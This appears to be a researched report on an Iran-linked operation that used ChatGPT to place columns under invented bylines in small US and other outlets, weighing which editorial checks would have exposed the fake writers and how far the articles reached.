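Adlerstein left it to PeaceVoice to check who Hoskins was. This is normal for syndicated columns, and a small weekly would gain little from a syndication service if it had to investigate every author itself. PeaceVoice was also in a much better position to check, because presumably only it dealt with the operators. It therefore bears more of the responsibility for the missed check, though the operators are responsible for the deception.

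But PeaceVoice is an advocacy think tank, and an editor can't assume that it vets authors as a large news agency would. It may have seen its job as choosing good commentary and left each newspaper to decide whether an author was acceptable. It may also have trusted other publications that had already published Hoskins. PeaceVoice said it was unaware of the deception, which is consistent with either explanation.

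Mina observes that newsrooms check facts diligently but largely assume that contributors are who they claim to be. The column's facts and tone may have been fine, in which case a second reading wouldn't have helped. Two organisations could each read the column carefully, find nothing wrong, and assume that the other had verified the author's identity.

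## What checks would have exposed the invented writers?

An editor who arranged a video call with Ervin Hoskins, asked for his bank details or checked the location shown on his social media accounts would probably have noticed that something was wrong. There is no sign that the operators had anyone who could play Hoskins in conversation. They had prepared well for a search, though, so an editor who only searched for his name would probably have been reassured.

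The table estimates whether each of eight checks would have exposed Hoskins. These estimates are judgements, because no editor is known to have tried most of the checks.

| Check | Would it have exposed Hoskins? | Cost to genuine writers |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for earlier articles | Probably not | Counts against beginners |
| Reading the biography | No | None |
| Looking at social media profiles | Probably not | Counts against people without accounts |
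| Reverse-searching the portrait | Probably not | None |
| Reading the account's location | Probably, once X began showing it in November 2025 | Can cast suspicion on travellers and VPN users |
| Phone or video call | Probably | A few minutes, but a risk for people in hiding |
| Identity or payment details | Probably, if the outlet insisted | High for people who need a pseudonym |
| AI-text detector | No | Possible false accusations |

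### Searching for the name

PeaceVoice and CounterPunch had already published Hoskins by September 2026, when the Port St. Joe Star ran its column, so a search for the name would have turned up earlier articles. Searches for other invented writers would have had similar results. The Jerusalem Post found a Noah Lamington article about Israeli politics in International Policy Digest and a Sophia Gonzalez column about diplomacy in the News Register. Ericka Feusier appeared to have written extensively for sites including Eurasia Review and IA Forum. Some of Feusier's articles were about unemployment in America, which would have made the author look less like a single-issue campaigner.

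An invented writer can build up a record like this quickly. TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles* dates the first byline of Margaux Blanchard, the invented freelancer whose work Wired and Business Insider removed, to April 2025. Wired published Blanchard in May. At least six publications eventually ran Blanchard's articles, and Techdirt points out that each one made the writer look more credible to the others.

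An editor can learn more from a search by checking when the writer's articles were published. OpenAI found nothing from the operation before July 2025, and it would be odd for a seasoned commentator to have no earlier work. But genuine writers can be new, so a short record is only a reason to ask more questions. It would be better to email an editor who ran one of the writer's earlier articles and ask whether anyone at that outlet had ever spoken to the writer.

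Editors should have given no weight to the Hoskins posts on Daily Kos. An editor who followed a link to one could have found the site's disclaimer that staff do not review community posts before publication, as Bot Mutiny reports.

### Biographies, profiles and portraits

Hoskins's biography named no employer and gave an editor almost nothing to check. The biography of Oliver Taylor, an invented commentator whom Reuters exposed in 2020, was easier to check because it said he was a student at the University of Birmingham. Reuters asked the university, which had no record of him.

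The vaguer biography was therefore safer for an impostor. An editor could have asked Hoskins for a home town, a former employer or the name of an editor who would vouch for the work. The operators could have invented all three, but each answer would have given the editor something to look up.

Social media profiles can make an invented writer look real. *Iran-Based Influence Network Used AI to Impersonate Western Journalists* (Miller, 2026) reports that the invented writer Alice Johnson had posted more than 100 times on X before the platform suspended the account. An editor who glanced at the page would have seen an active commentator. The Iranian network that Meta disrupted in March 2026 went further, giving its fake journalists and commentators detailed backstories and several AI-generated photos each, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

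A profile may not belong to whoever wrote the article. Days after the trade publication Press Gazette exposed Blanchard, an X account appeared in Blanchard's name, which anyone could have opened.

Checking when a writer's social media account began posting can help. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, studied eight pro-Iran accounts on X that posed as Chinese, Russian or North Korean. Seven began posting after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the eighth began a day earlier. By 11 March the eight had reposted one another 286 times. Nobody has linked these accounts to Bogus Bylines, and an editor judging a single column is unlikely to count reposts. But the date of an account's first post is easy to find, and an editor would have reason to look more closely at a supposedly veteran writer whose account began posting the week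 a war started.

A reverse image search finds other copies of a picture online, so it works well for detecting stolen photos. In 2020 the Daily Beast exposed a network of invented commentators on the Middle East. The photo used for one of them, Raphael Badani, was stolen from a Californian businessman who had nothing to do with the articles.

The same search would probably have failed on Hoskins, whose AI-made portrait had no original owner to find. At best it would have led to Hoskins's other profiles. OpenAI's verification tool would have been more useful. Its result would have been a good reason to ask for a call, though not proof that Hoskins was invented, since some real freelancers use AI-made portraits.

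### Hoskins's location

The location information was the best clue an editor could have found without contacting Hoskins. The X label pointed to West Asia and the Instagram label to Iran, and neither fits an American freelancer who never mentions living abroad. The check takes about a minute, and it would have worked on more than one of the invented writers, since The Jerusalem Post reported that several had accounts run from Iran or elsewhere in West Asia.

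An American can live in Tehran or open an app while travelling, so an editor who saw the mismatch should have asked about it before rejecting anything. Hoskins would then have had to explain why a writer on the Iran war had left out something so relevant.

X's location label can be useful even when it is vague. FDD found that six of the eight accounts it examined either had West Asia as their location or connected through the West Asia Android app. That was strong evidence against their claims to be Chinese, Russian or North Korean, though FDD still could not say exactly where the operators were. An editor hardly needs the exact location to know that the author's story is doubtful.

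Operators can also hide their location. X is blocked in Iran, so most people there use VPNs to reach it, and their accounts may appear to be in another country. Iran International's *Iranian pro-government users apologize as X unmasks internet privileges* (2025) reports that the location feature X introduced that November revealed that several pro-government activists had unrestricted internet access, a privilege the authorities give to very few people. Some apologised publicly.

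The people behind Hoskins used VPNs for ChatGPT but evidently failed to hide their location on Instagram. They may have been careless, or may not have known what the platform would display. A more careful operation could hide its location, so an American location on an account is only weak evidence that its owner is in America.

X's feature didn't exist at the time of the first known article in July 2025, but it had been available for about four months when the operators sped up in March 2026. PeaceVoice probably had the best opportunity to check, because it published Hoskins's Kushner column before Meta removed the Instagram account. The clearest label was gone by the time the Star ran its column.

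A false location is good evidence of deception but does little to identify who is responsible. The Free Press Journal's *X Officials Discover Pakistan-Based Operator Behind 31 'Iran War Monitor' Accounts* describes one account whose owner claimed to be a journalist in northern Gaza and shared an AI-generated video of an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv. X traced the account to an operator in Pakistan, who may have been acting only for money. X suspended the whole network and cut off its access to payments from the platform.

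### Calls and payments

A call would have been difficult for the operators, who preferred to write their instructions in Persian. Whoever answered would have had to pass as an American and discuss the column without preparation. Email is a much weaker test, since ChatGPT could have written Hoskins's replies.

The operators could have refused a call, blamed a bad connection or hired a fluent speaker. Software can also now alter a voice or face during a live conversation. Even so, handling calls from a dozen or more outlets for each of seven writers would have been a lot of work, and the operators could have slipped up in any of them. Some impostors can't even be reached by phone. When Reuters called the number that Oliver Taylor had given to editors, it reached an automated error message.

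Wired's payment process exposed Blanchard. According to MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*, the writer couldn't supply enough information for the magazine's payment system and insisted on PayPal or a check. Wired became suspicious and removed the article within days of publication. The magazine was lucky that its accounting procedure caught what its editors had missed. Requesting the same details before publication would have kept the article off the site.

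The operators of Bogus Bylines would have found an American payment form at least as hard to complete, because US sanctions make it very difficult for anyone in Iran to hold an American bank account. A contractor could have recruited someone abroad to receive the money, but that person would have been another potential witness.

Asking for payment details works best against writers who want the fee. Small opinion sites often pay contributors little or nothing, and an influence operation with a sponsor can afford to write for free. Another fake freelancer, who used AI and a pseudonym, may have been after the money. An editor at the London business newspaper City AM traced that writer to Nairobi, according to Press Gazette. The operators of Bogus Bylines wanted the articles in print and would presumably have waived a fee.

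An outlet could ask every contributor, paid or not, for an identity document. But a small newsroom has no good way to tell a real passport from a forged image of one, and it would have to keep the copies secure. A writer's refusal would also be hard to interpret, because honest people have good reasons to refuse.

### Why earlier impostors were easier to catch

Details in their own stories exposed some of the best-known invented freelancers. Blanchard pitched Jacob Furedi, the editor of the newsletter Dispatch, a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where people trained as death investigators. Furedi looked for the town and found that it didn't exist, according to The Mill, and then contacted Press Gazette. Its reporters tried to trace the people named in Blanchard's published stories, and most of the stories included people they could not verify.

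Victoria Goldiee's case was similar. In 2025 Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local in Toronto, became suspicious of a pitch from Goldiee and contacted people quoted in Goldiee's earlier articles. Some said they had never spoken to Goldiee.

These checks would have found much less in the Hoskins columns. The Kushner column relies on public facts, so it needs no invented town or interview. An editor who confirmed those facts might only have trusted the author more.

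Wired said that its Blanchard article had not gone through a proper fact-check or a final edit by a senior editor, according to Tobitt, in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. Following that procedure makes sense for a magazine that publishes reported features, but an opinion editor who applied the same standard to the Hoskins column might still have published it.

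The Forward's *Fake journalists spread anti-Israel disinformation, may be part of Iranian plot* reports that three invented journalists from an older group, possibly linked to Iran, posted dozens of fake stories on social media that seemed to come from reputable news outlets. Some of these stories reached legitimate news sites. An editor could have caught them by looking for the original on the supposed source's site. That check would not have exposed the Bogus Bylines writers, because links to their earlier articles led to real pages on real sites.

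### Rules about AI-written text

PeaceVoice's ban on AI-written submissions did not keep Hoskins out, and a stricter ban would probably have done little better, because people who invent an author will also lie about how they wrote the text. Honest contributors are more likely to obey such a ban, including those who would have used a chatbot only to correct their English.

Software for detecting AI text would not have reliably exposed the invented writers. Wired ran the Blanchard article through two detectors, and both classified it as probably human-written. If the operators gave ChatGPT finished English drafts to revise, as they did elsewhere, the Hoskins columns would probably have been at least as hard to detect. Detectors also sometimes flag human writing, so an editor who relied on them would eventually accuse some writers falsely.

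Even a perfect AI-text detector could not have shown whether Hoskins was a real person. If it had flagged the Kushner column, the editor would have learned only that someone used AI, which many real freelancers do, and an invented writer's column could also have passed. Outlets may have other good reasons to restrict AI text, such as protecting the quality of their writing.

A rule about identity would be more useful. An outlet could ask contributors to confirm in writing that they are using their own name or have told the editor about a pseudonym, and to say whether anyone else paid for or prepared the article. The operators would have lied about this too, but an honest writer might mention a client when asked, and the outlet would have a clear reason to act once it discovered a lie.

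### The case against stricter checks

Editors have reasonable objections to these checks. Many opinion sites and local papers have tiny staffs and take outside columns partly because those cost little or nothing. Pixel Envy's *The ‘Margaux Blanchard’ Saga*, a blog post, suggests that staff cuts and pressure to publish more stories faster made it easier for Blanchard to succeed, though it doesn't excuse Wired or Business Insider. These pressures are worse at a small weekly. If an outlet took five columns a day from new writers and spent ten minutes calling each one, the calls would take nearly an hour a day, and most would only confirm that the writer was real.

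These checks would burden some genuine writers much more. An Iranian who criticises the government from inside the country may need a pseudonym, connect through a VPN and be unable to appear on video. Such a writer would fail several of the checks that Hoskins would have failed, but for legitimate reasons. If someone broke into a small newsroom's email account, a copy of the writer's passport stored there could also put the writer in danger.

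An outlet can still print a pseudonym without being deceived. One editor can know who the writer is and tell readers that the name is false. If it is too dangerous for the editor to know, a human rights group or a journalist who knows the writer could vouch for them. Some people with something important to say would still lose the chance to publish it. That is a serious loss, but fewer people would be excluded if outlets allowed exceptions than if they demanded a passport from everyone.

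Suspicion can also do damage. Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, told the Washington Post that members of its community already accuse one another of being bots or fake accounts just because they disagree, Сизов reports. He said an operation like this makes the problem worse. Editors who respond to Bogus Bylines by distrusting anyone who opposes the war with Iran will mostly be distrusting real people. It would be fairer to check every new contributor in the same way, whatever the column argues.

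Editors still have a strong reason to call writers before publishing them for the first time. A call takes a few minutes, doesn't require anyone to store documents, and would probably have exposed Hoskins. Editors can make exceptions for writers who explain why they can't talk. Sites that let anyone post can't call every user, but they could call people before promoting their work on the front page.

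For syndicated columns, it makes most sense for the service to call the writer, since one conversation with Hoskins could have protected every paper that PeaceVoice supplied. David Adlerstein could also have asked PeaceVoice whether anyone there had spoken to Hoskins.

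## What did RFE/RL and ABC Australia find?

RFE/RL profiled Ervin Hoskins, one of the seven invented writers, and traced one column to three websites. ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, found at least two articles about Australia under the name Alice Johnson. Both broadcasters started from OpenAI's findings that the writers did not exist and that the people behind them were in Iran. OpenAI had also published the writers' names, so the reporters knew whom to search for, which made their job much easier than an editor's.

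### RFE/RL's profile of Hoskins

Frud Bezhan and Sindre Langmoen profiled Hoskins in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* on 9 October 2026, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. RFE/RL also published the story in other languages. According to the Balkan version, *Kako su iranski operativci koristili ChatGPT za objavljivanje lažnih priča u medijima*, smaller American outlets had published dozens of articles against the war under Hoskins's name in recent months. Сизов reposted a longer version in Ukrainian on 18 October, crediting Radio Svoboda, part of RFE/RL.

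"Dozens" of articles would make Hoskins one of the most prolific of the seven writers, since almost 100 articles divided equally would be about 14 each. But reprints may have inflated the figure for Hoskins, since the column about Jared Kushner appeared at least three times.

Сизов reports that CounterPunch and LA Progressive, a news and opinion site in Los Angeles, ran that column under similar headlines in the days after PeaceVoice published it on 12 June. This confirms that CounterPunch's listing, which could have referred to a different article on the same subject, was for this column. It also adds LA Progressive to the outlets known to have published the operation's work.

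PeaceVoice probably passed the column on to the other two sites, since it was the first to publish it. If so, the operators had to persuade only one organisation to get the column onto three sites.

The Radio Svoboda version links to archived copies of the column, so readers can still judge the text for themselves if the sites remove it.

Middle East Monitor's author page for Hoskins dates from 29 April 2026, more than six weeks before PeaceVoice published the Kushner column. Anyone at PeaceVoice who searched for the name in June could have found that page on an established site. Middle East Monitor had also published Alice Johnson in March, and its editors had no obvious reason to suspect that the two writers were connected.

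### Was the Kushner column one-sided?

The Radio Svoboda version accepts that Kushner's possible conflicts of interest are a legitimate subject. Leading American publications had covered them repeatedly, and The New Yorker published a long investigation in September 2026, about three months after the Hoskins column. But RFE/RL still considered the column one-sided, for several reasons:

- It gives very little space to Kushner's defence.
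- It suggests that Kushner's financial interests influence American policy on Iran, without clear evidence.
- It ignores other reasons for the policy, such as concern about Iran's nuclear programme and long-standing ties with Israel and Saudi Arabia.
- Its headline uses the loaded word "privatization".

The nuclear programme is the most serious omission. American presidents of both parties were already citing it as a main reason for putting pressure on Iran long before Kushner had a private equity firm. A reader can't judge how much Kushner's investments matter without considering what the policy would have been anyway. RFE/RL is also right about the lack of evidence.

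The complaint about allies is weaker because the author does discuss American closeness to Israel and Saudi Arabia, but treats it as part of the problem. The complaint about the headline is even weaker, since opinion headlines usually take a side and editors often write them.

None of these faults would have helped an editor recognise an invented writer. An editor who noticed in June that the column left out the nuclear programme could have asked for a paragraph on it, and the operators would probably have supplied one, which would have made the column fairer without exposing the false byline.

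### Where RFE/RL went further than OpenAI

Langmoen and Bezhan say Hoskins's articles present the United States as the aggressor, Israel as an unreliable ally and Iran as a defiant underdog. According to i24NEWS, OpenAI described the operation's social media comments in very similar terms. The reporters may have found the same themes in the articles, or they may have borrowed OpenAI's summary of the comments. The description fits the Kushner column poorly, though it may fit other Hoskins articles better.

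RFE/RL's English headline blames "Iranian operatives", which could mean anyone working from Iran. The Radio Svoboda version makes a stronger claim, that Iran's intelligence services created the writers. In one place it attributes this claim to OpenAI, but OpenAI did not blame the Iranian government.

Editors may have introduced the mistake when they rewrote the story for different audiences. It matters because someone who read only this version would think that OpenAI had traced the operation to the Iranian state. RFE/RL also gets its funding from the American government, which was one side in the war. RFE/RL discloses this, and the funding is no reason to doubt its reporting on where the Kushner column appeared, which anyone can check.

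According to the same version of the story, the invented writers' social media accounts actively shared one another's posts. A reporter who suspected Hoskins might have found some of the other six by looking at whose work the account promoted. This would have been only a lead, because real commentators who agree with each other also share each other's posts.

According to the Radio Svoboda version, all seven writers had profiles and AI-made portraits. Mina says only that several had supporting profiles. Hoskins's portrait is the only one that OpenAI's verification tool is known to have identified as AI-made. It is safer to say "several" until someone documents the rest.

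RFE/RL also reports that the articles appeared in left-wing, right-wing and libertarian American outlets. Most of the American outlets named by reporters are on the left, though Antiwar.com has libertarian roots. So some of the unnamed outlets are probably conservative, and the operators may have been better at appealing to right-wing opponents of the war than the public list suggests.

The story also mentions an older Russian operation that OpenAI had brought up. In 2020, people linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company known as a "troll factory", ran a fake news site called PeaceData and recruited real journalists who didn't know whom they were writing for. Bogus Bylines instead used fake journalists at real publications, so PeaceData is more like Dark Clark's fake think tank.

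### Alice Johnson's articles about Australia

ABC published its investigation on 24 November 2026, almost seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Cedar News' *Iran-based operation used ChatGPT to create fake news, influence Australians* (2026) reproduces ABC's headline and opening sentence. Miller summarises the findings at greater length for Iran News Update, a site hostile to the Iranian government. Miller's summary is a reasonable source for what ABC found, but less reliable on the operators' aims.

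The first Johnson article appeared in Middle East Monitor in March 2026. It was about the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers carry oil out of the Persian Gulf. Australia had no immediate plan to send warships there, and the article presented this as evidence of a split between Washington and its allies.

This is weak evidence of a split. A government may have no immediate plan because it opposes a mission, hasn't decided yet, or has no suitable ship available. Australia could also have supported the United States in other ways. A convincing case would have needed statements from Australian ministers or evidence of similar hesitation by several other allies.

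Geopolitical Monitor published the second article about a month later. Australia had cut its fuel taxes, and the article argued that the war forced Western countries to absorb its economic costs. This argument is better, because when a government cuts fuel tax in response to expensive oil, drivers pay less and the treasury loses revenue, so public finances do absorb part of the cost. But a tax cut is also a political choice, and "forced" makes it sound as though the Australian government had no alternative.

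The articles discussed real events but were attributed to fake authors. Australia did cut fuel taxes, and the first article used a real government position to make its argument. ABC's headline, which says that the operation used ChatGPT to create "fake news", is misleading if it means that the events were invented.

The opening sentence that Cedar News reproduces could also suggest that AI created a journalist that then wrote the articles by itself. It is unclear how much of the two Johnson articles came from a chatbot.

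### Johnson's posts

Several of the more than 100 posts on Johnson's X account were about Australian politics. Some included videos of protests in Sydney against a visit by Israel's president, Isaac Herzog. The account also showed Grace Tame, a former Australian of the Year, criticising Israel.

Herzog visited Australia in February 2026, shortly before the war with Iran began. If the account posted the protest videos at the time, its operators were already following Australian politics before anyone was asking whether Australia would send warships to the Strait of Hormuz. X has suspended the account, so the dates of the posts are harder for outsiders to check.

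The protesters in Sydney were real, and Tame had expressed a real opinion, so Miller's description of Australia's divisions over the war as "manufactured" is unfair to the people in the videos. The operators used disagreements that already existed. There is no evidence that Tame or the protesters knew about Johnson, and an account run from Iran can share anyone's video without making that person part of an influence operation.

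The posts are better evidence of interest in Australia than the articles. A column about the war might mention Australian warships only because allied navies were in the news. Tame is much less well known abroad, so whoever ran the account either followed Australian politics fairly closely or was sharing whatever criticism of Israel was popular that week. A full copy of the account would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether Johnson posted about Australia more than about other countries.

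### Was Australia a target?

There is good evidence that Australia was a subject of the operation, but weak evidence of a campaign aimed at Australians. ABC says in its opening sentence that Johnson wrote about Australia's involvement in the war. In its headline, it goes a little further and says the operation was meant to influence Australians. Miller says that it "specifically targeted Australian public opinion".

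Two articles are about 2% of the total. The operation's articles were mostly about world politics during a war that involved oil supplies and American alliances, so many countries would have come up. ABC looked for references to Australia and found them, but a Canadian or Japanese broadcaster could probably find something about its own country in the same articles.

The two articles appeared in a British and a Canadian outlet. Nobody has reported that an Australian outlet published any of the seven writers, though Australia has opinion sites that accept outside contributions. The operators tailored their pitches to individual publications, so they could have tailored some to Australian editors. If they tried and failed, the rejected pitches would be in the ChatGPT records, where OpenAI could have found them.

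The articles' arguments would have been at least as useful for influencing Americans as Australians. An article saying that Australia hasn't promised any warships tells American readers that their allies don't want to join the war. An article about Australian fuel taxes tells them that the war is hurting friendly countries. Neither article told Australians much new about their own government, although the first might have made staying out of the war seem more normal.

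There are still reasons to take ABC's concern seriously. ABC estimated that one of the two outlets had a fair number of Australian visitors. It also reported finding "at least" two articles, so there could be more. The question of warships was still open in March, so an outsider who wanted to keep Australia out of the war would have had the most reason to try then.

In August 2025 the Australian government expelled Iran's ambassador after its domestic intelligence agency concluded that Iran had directed arson attacks on a kosher restaurant in Sydney and a synagogue in Melbourne. This dispute makes it more believable that someone working for the Iranian government would want to influence Australians, but it doesn't show who was behind Bogus Bylines.

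The articles and posts suggest that the operation was mainly concerned with the United States and had a minor interest in Australia. If the prompts showed that the operators had asked ChatGPT to write for Australian readers, or to prepare pitches for Australian outlets, it would be fair to speak of a campaign aimed at Australia even if only two articles were published.

### The Australian government's response

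Penny Wong, Australia's foreign minister, planned to raise the operation in parliament on 25 November, the day after ABC published its story. According to Miller, Wong was expected to present it as an example of how foreign actors exploit artificial intelligence. Miller's article came out on 26 November but still described the speech as expected, so it does not confirm what Wong said.

"Foreign actors" is a suitably broad term for the people behind Bogus Bylines, because it covers a hired firm as well as a government.

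A public warning was also one of the few things Australia could do, because the operators and both outlets were abroad. Since 2018 Australia has required people who try to influence its politics on behalf of foreign governments to register publicly, but people who invent a journalist to hide their identity are unlikely to do so. The government could have contacted the two outlets or asked OpenAI for the material on Australia. It is unclear whether it did either.

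A foreign minister's speech would also have brought Johnson's articles to the attention of many Australians who had never heard of them. Any public warning has this drawback, but it is a small one here because people would have learned about the articles and the false byline at the same time.

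## How many people did the articles reach, and did they persuade anyone?

Nobody has published a count of the articles' readers, or any evidence that the articles changed anyone's mind. The figures in the news coverage are for the outlets' total audiences, which are far larger than the readership of any one article. The articles probably reached more people than the operation's social media comments, because the outlets already had regular readers.

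### What the rating means

OpenAI rated the operation Category 4 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation's material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. Ben Nimmo published the scale in 2020, before he joined OpenAI.

| Category | How far the material spreads | Example from OpenAI's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Storm-2035 in 2025 |
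| 2 | Several platforms without catching on, or several communities on one platform | The Bogus Bylines comments |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Stop News, a Russian operation, as first rated in 2024 |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into the mainstream press | The Bogus Bylines articles |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people respond to it or repeat it | Dark Clark |
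| 6 | It leads to a policy change or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | None |

The Jerusalem Post confirms OpenAI's rating of 4 and says it reflected the operators' success in getting into mainstream outlets. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI rated the comments separately. OpenAI gave the Russian operation, Dark Clark, a 5 because one of its fakes drew a public response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

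These ratings are high by OpenAI's standards. None of the five operations it exposed in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). But an earlier operation also got articles into real publications. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese actor who used ChatGPT to write anti-American articles in Spanish, which mainstream Latin American outlets published.

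In *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, Johnson (2026) calls the ratings a measure of "severity", which is misleading. The scale measures where material spreads, so a mild column in a small newspaper can be rated as high as a dangerous hoax.

Calling most of these outlets "mainstream" is also a stretch. Antoniuk describes them as mainly small and midsize publications, and few people would use the word for Antiwar.com. Category 4 is still a better fit than Category 3, because editors outside the operation chose to publish the articles.

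The scale also doesn't measure audience size. OpenAI originally put Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships". When OpenAI reviewed Stop News again in 2025, the operation's YouTube channel listed about 255,000 views across 50 videos, and one of its TikTok videos had 63,300. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. Bogus Bylines could easily have had a smaller audience than Stop News, despite its higher rating.

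### Why articles probably did better than comments

The comments got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. It says those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

An established site already has readers, which a new fake account lacks. In 2024, LAist quoted Nimmo as saying that operators without a credible way to get content in front of people are "going to struggle", however much of it AI lets them write. The people behind Bogus Bylines reached readers through other people's publications. Mina reports that some outlets also promoted the articles on their own social media accounts.

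But the pattern OpenAI describes could be partly circular. If the company judges reach by the Breakout Scale, then any operation that gets into the mainstream press will score at least a 4, even if hardly anyone reads the articles. Reader numbers would settle this, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have had them.

### Two million followers

In August 2026, one outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million followers on Facebook, more than 544,000 on Instagram and about 355,000 on X. The Jerusalem Post, which gives these figures, says in a subheading that outlets shared the articles "to millions of social media followers".

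OpenAI didn't name the outlet, but it was probably Middle East Monitor. According to Miller, ABC found that Middle East Monitor had more than two million Facebook followers and had shared Alice Johnson's article about the Strait of Hormuz there. If this is the same outlet, the largest audience figures in the coverage all describe one site. Adding the three counts together would overstate its audience, because many people follow a publication on more than one platform.

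Facebook normally shows a page's post to a small share of its followers, and most people who see a link don't open it. If 2% of two million followers saw the Hormuz post and 1% of those clicked on it, 40,000 people would have seen the headline and 400 would have opened the article. These percentages are only illustrative, but any realistic ones would put the readership far below two million.

Follower counts themselves can also be unreliable. In another case, OpenAI found an X account with 17,000 followers that someone had probably hijacked and renamed, and warned that the count should be treated with caution. Nothing suggests that Middle East Monitor's followers are fake, though some may have stopped using Facebook years ago.

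### 22,000 visits from Australia

ABC also reported that Middle East Monitor had about 22,000 visits from Australia in October 2026. Miller's summary gives this figure right after describing the Hormuz article, so a hurried reader could mistake it for the article's audience. The figure is an estimate for the whole site, and it is almost no help in working out how many Australians read the article.

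October is the wrong month for estimating the article's readership, because the article appeared in March and most opinion columns get nearly all their readers within a few days. OpenAI's disclosure on 8 October may also have raised that month's traffic by sending curious people and reporters to the site. Middle East Monitor had already begun taking down the invented writers' pages, so the article may not have been online for most of the month.

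The figure of 22,000 Australian visits a month also covers the whole site, which has an archive of many thousands of articles. Spread evenly over just 500 articles, those visits would come to 44 each. Real traffic is much less even, so the Hormuz article could have had five Australian readers in March or a thousand.

The number counts visits rather than people, so someone who opened the site every morning in October would account for 31 of them. Semrush, a marketing company, estimated the number from the browsing of a sample of internet users. Such estimates are useful for comparing large sites but less reliable for one country's visits to a fairly small site.

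The operators' internal reports exaggerated their reach in a similar way, but ABC's exaggeration was more excusable because ABC had no access to the article's own figures.

### What would settle it

The outlets could answer most of this from their own records. Website software normally records how many people opened each page, when, from which country and through which link, and often how long they stayed. Middle East Monitor could look up the March 2026 figures for the Hormuz article, unless it has deleted the records. Facebook shows page owners how many people saw a post and how many clicked on it. These figures would replace all the estimates above.

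Daily Kos could do the same for the Hoskins posts, which were still up when NPR published its story. For syndicated columns, PeaceVoice would need to say which papers it sent them to, and each paper would need to say whether it printed them. The Port St. Joe Star's print readership can't be very large in a county of about 15,000 people.

Without such records, only a rough guess is possible. If the average article had 1,000 readers, people opened the operation's articles about 100,000 times in fifteen months. The true average could be as low as 100 readers or as high as several thousand.

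### Storm-2035

Even the low end of that guess would probably be an improvement on Storm-2035, the Iranian operation whose accounts OpenAI banned in 2024 and again in 2025.

In 2024, the operators put their articles on five websites, some of which posed as progressive and others as conservative. OpenAI found no evidence that people shared the articles widely on social media. More than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram posted comments, which drew little or no response.

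The operators who returned in 2025 posted only on X. OpenAI found that a typical post got between 150 and 350 views and no likes, shares or replies. It put this activity in Category 1.

The comparison favours Bogus Bylines, but OpenAI measured the two operations differently. View counts on X are public, but only a site's owner knows how many people opened an article. A view on X can also mean that someone scrolled past without reading. A few hundred people who read a whole column about Jared Kushner would be a more valuable audience than a few thousand who scrolled past a slogan. The columns in real outlets very likely had more readers than those on the Storm-2035 sites, but OpenAI has not published numbers to prove it.

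### Did the articles change anyone's mind?

An article can reach many readers without persuading them. DiResta (2026) makes this distinction about foreign influence campaigns in general in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, published three days before OpenAI's disclosure. AI can help operators produce more and better material, but whether their campaigns influence public opinion is still an open question.

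Studies of earlier campaigns reach different conclusions, mainly because they measure different things. Eady and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users before and after the 2016 election and checked who had been exposed to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in people's attitudes or votes.

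Goldstein and colleagues (2024) got a very different result in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They showed Americans either short articles from real covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian, or versions written by GPT-3, an early language model. About 24% of people who had not read an article agreed with its main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read the GPT-3 version.

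Ordinary opinion columns can persuade readers too. In *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) gave people real columns to read and found that their views moved towards the author's. Some of the effect remained a month later.

These results are compatible. A column can persuade people whom a researcher asks to read it, while a campaign has no visible effect because few people see it and most of those already agree. The experiments on articles are closer in format to Bogus Bylines, whose operators placed full columns, but their participants didn't choose what to read. People who visit Antiwar.com during a war with Iran have usually made up their minds about the war, so there were few readers there whom Jenny Williams's essay could convert.

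The Star serves a Republican county, so it offered a better chance of persuading someone, but it was one of the smallest outlets. The operators seem to have had their largest audiences at outlets whose readers were already the most likely to agree with the articles.

The articles also added very little to what people could already read, because real American writers published plenty of columns against the war. If a reader of Common Dreams turned against the war in April 2026, it would be very hard to say that the articles published under the name Ericka Feusier were the reason.

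The articles may still have had effects that a survey on the war would miss. They could have made people who already opposed the war more confident, or given them new arguments to repeat. If a contractor ran the operation, it needed to persuade its client more than anyone else.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the columns persuade readers by showing the Hoskins column on the cost of the war to a random half of a group and then asking everyone about the war. They could also tell some readers that the author was an American freelancer and others that the column came from an operation in Iran, to measure how much the false byline helped. They would still need readership figures to estimate how many people the column persuaded in September 2026.

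### Does publicity make the operation look bigger?

Far more people have probably heard of Ervin Hoskins from the Washington Post, NPR and RFE/RL than ever read a Hoskins column. Some researchers worry that such coverage helps the operators. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, has argued that Americans greatly exaggerated the effect of Russia's online trolls in 2016, and that the exaggeration helped Russia. Meta uses the term "perception hacking" for attempts to make people believe that an influence operation is everywhere, which can damage trust even if the operation has hardly any audience.

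After Microsoft exposed the Iranian group Storm-2035 in 2024, a ChatGPT user in the group asked for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI did not find the article online. A firm that runs campaigns for hire could similarly use a Category 4 rating as an advertisement.

The reply is that keeping quiet would have been worse, because editors could not look out for the seven names without being told them. Readers, even if there were few of them, also had a right to know that the columns' authors were invented.

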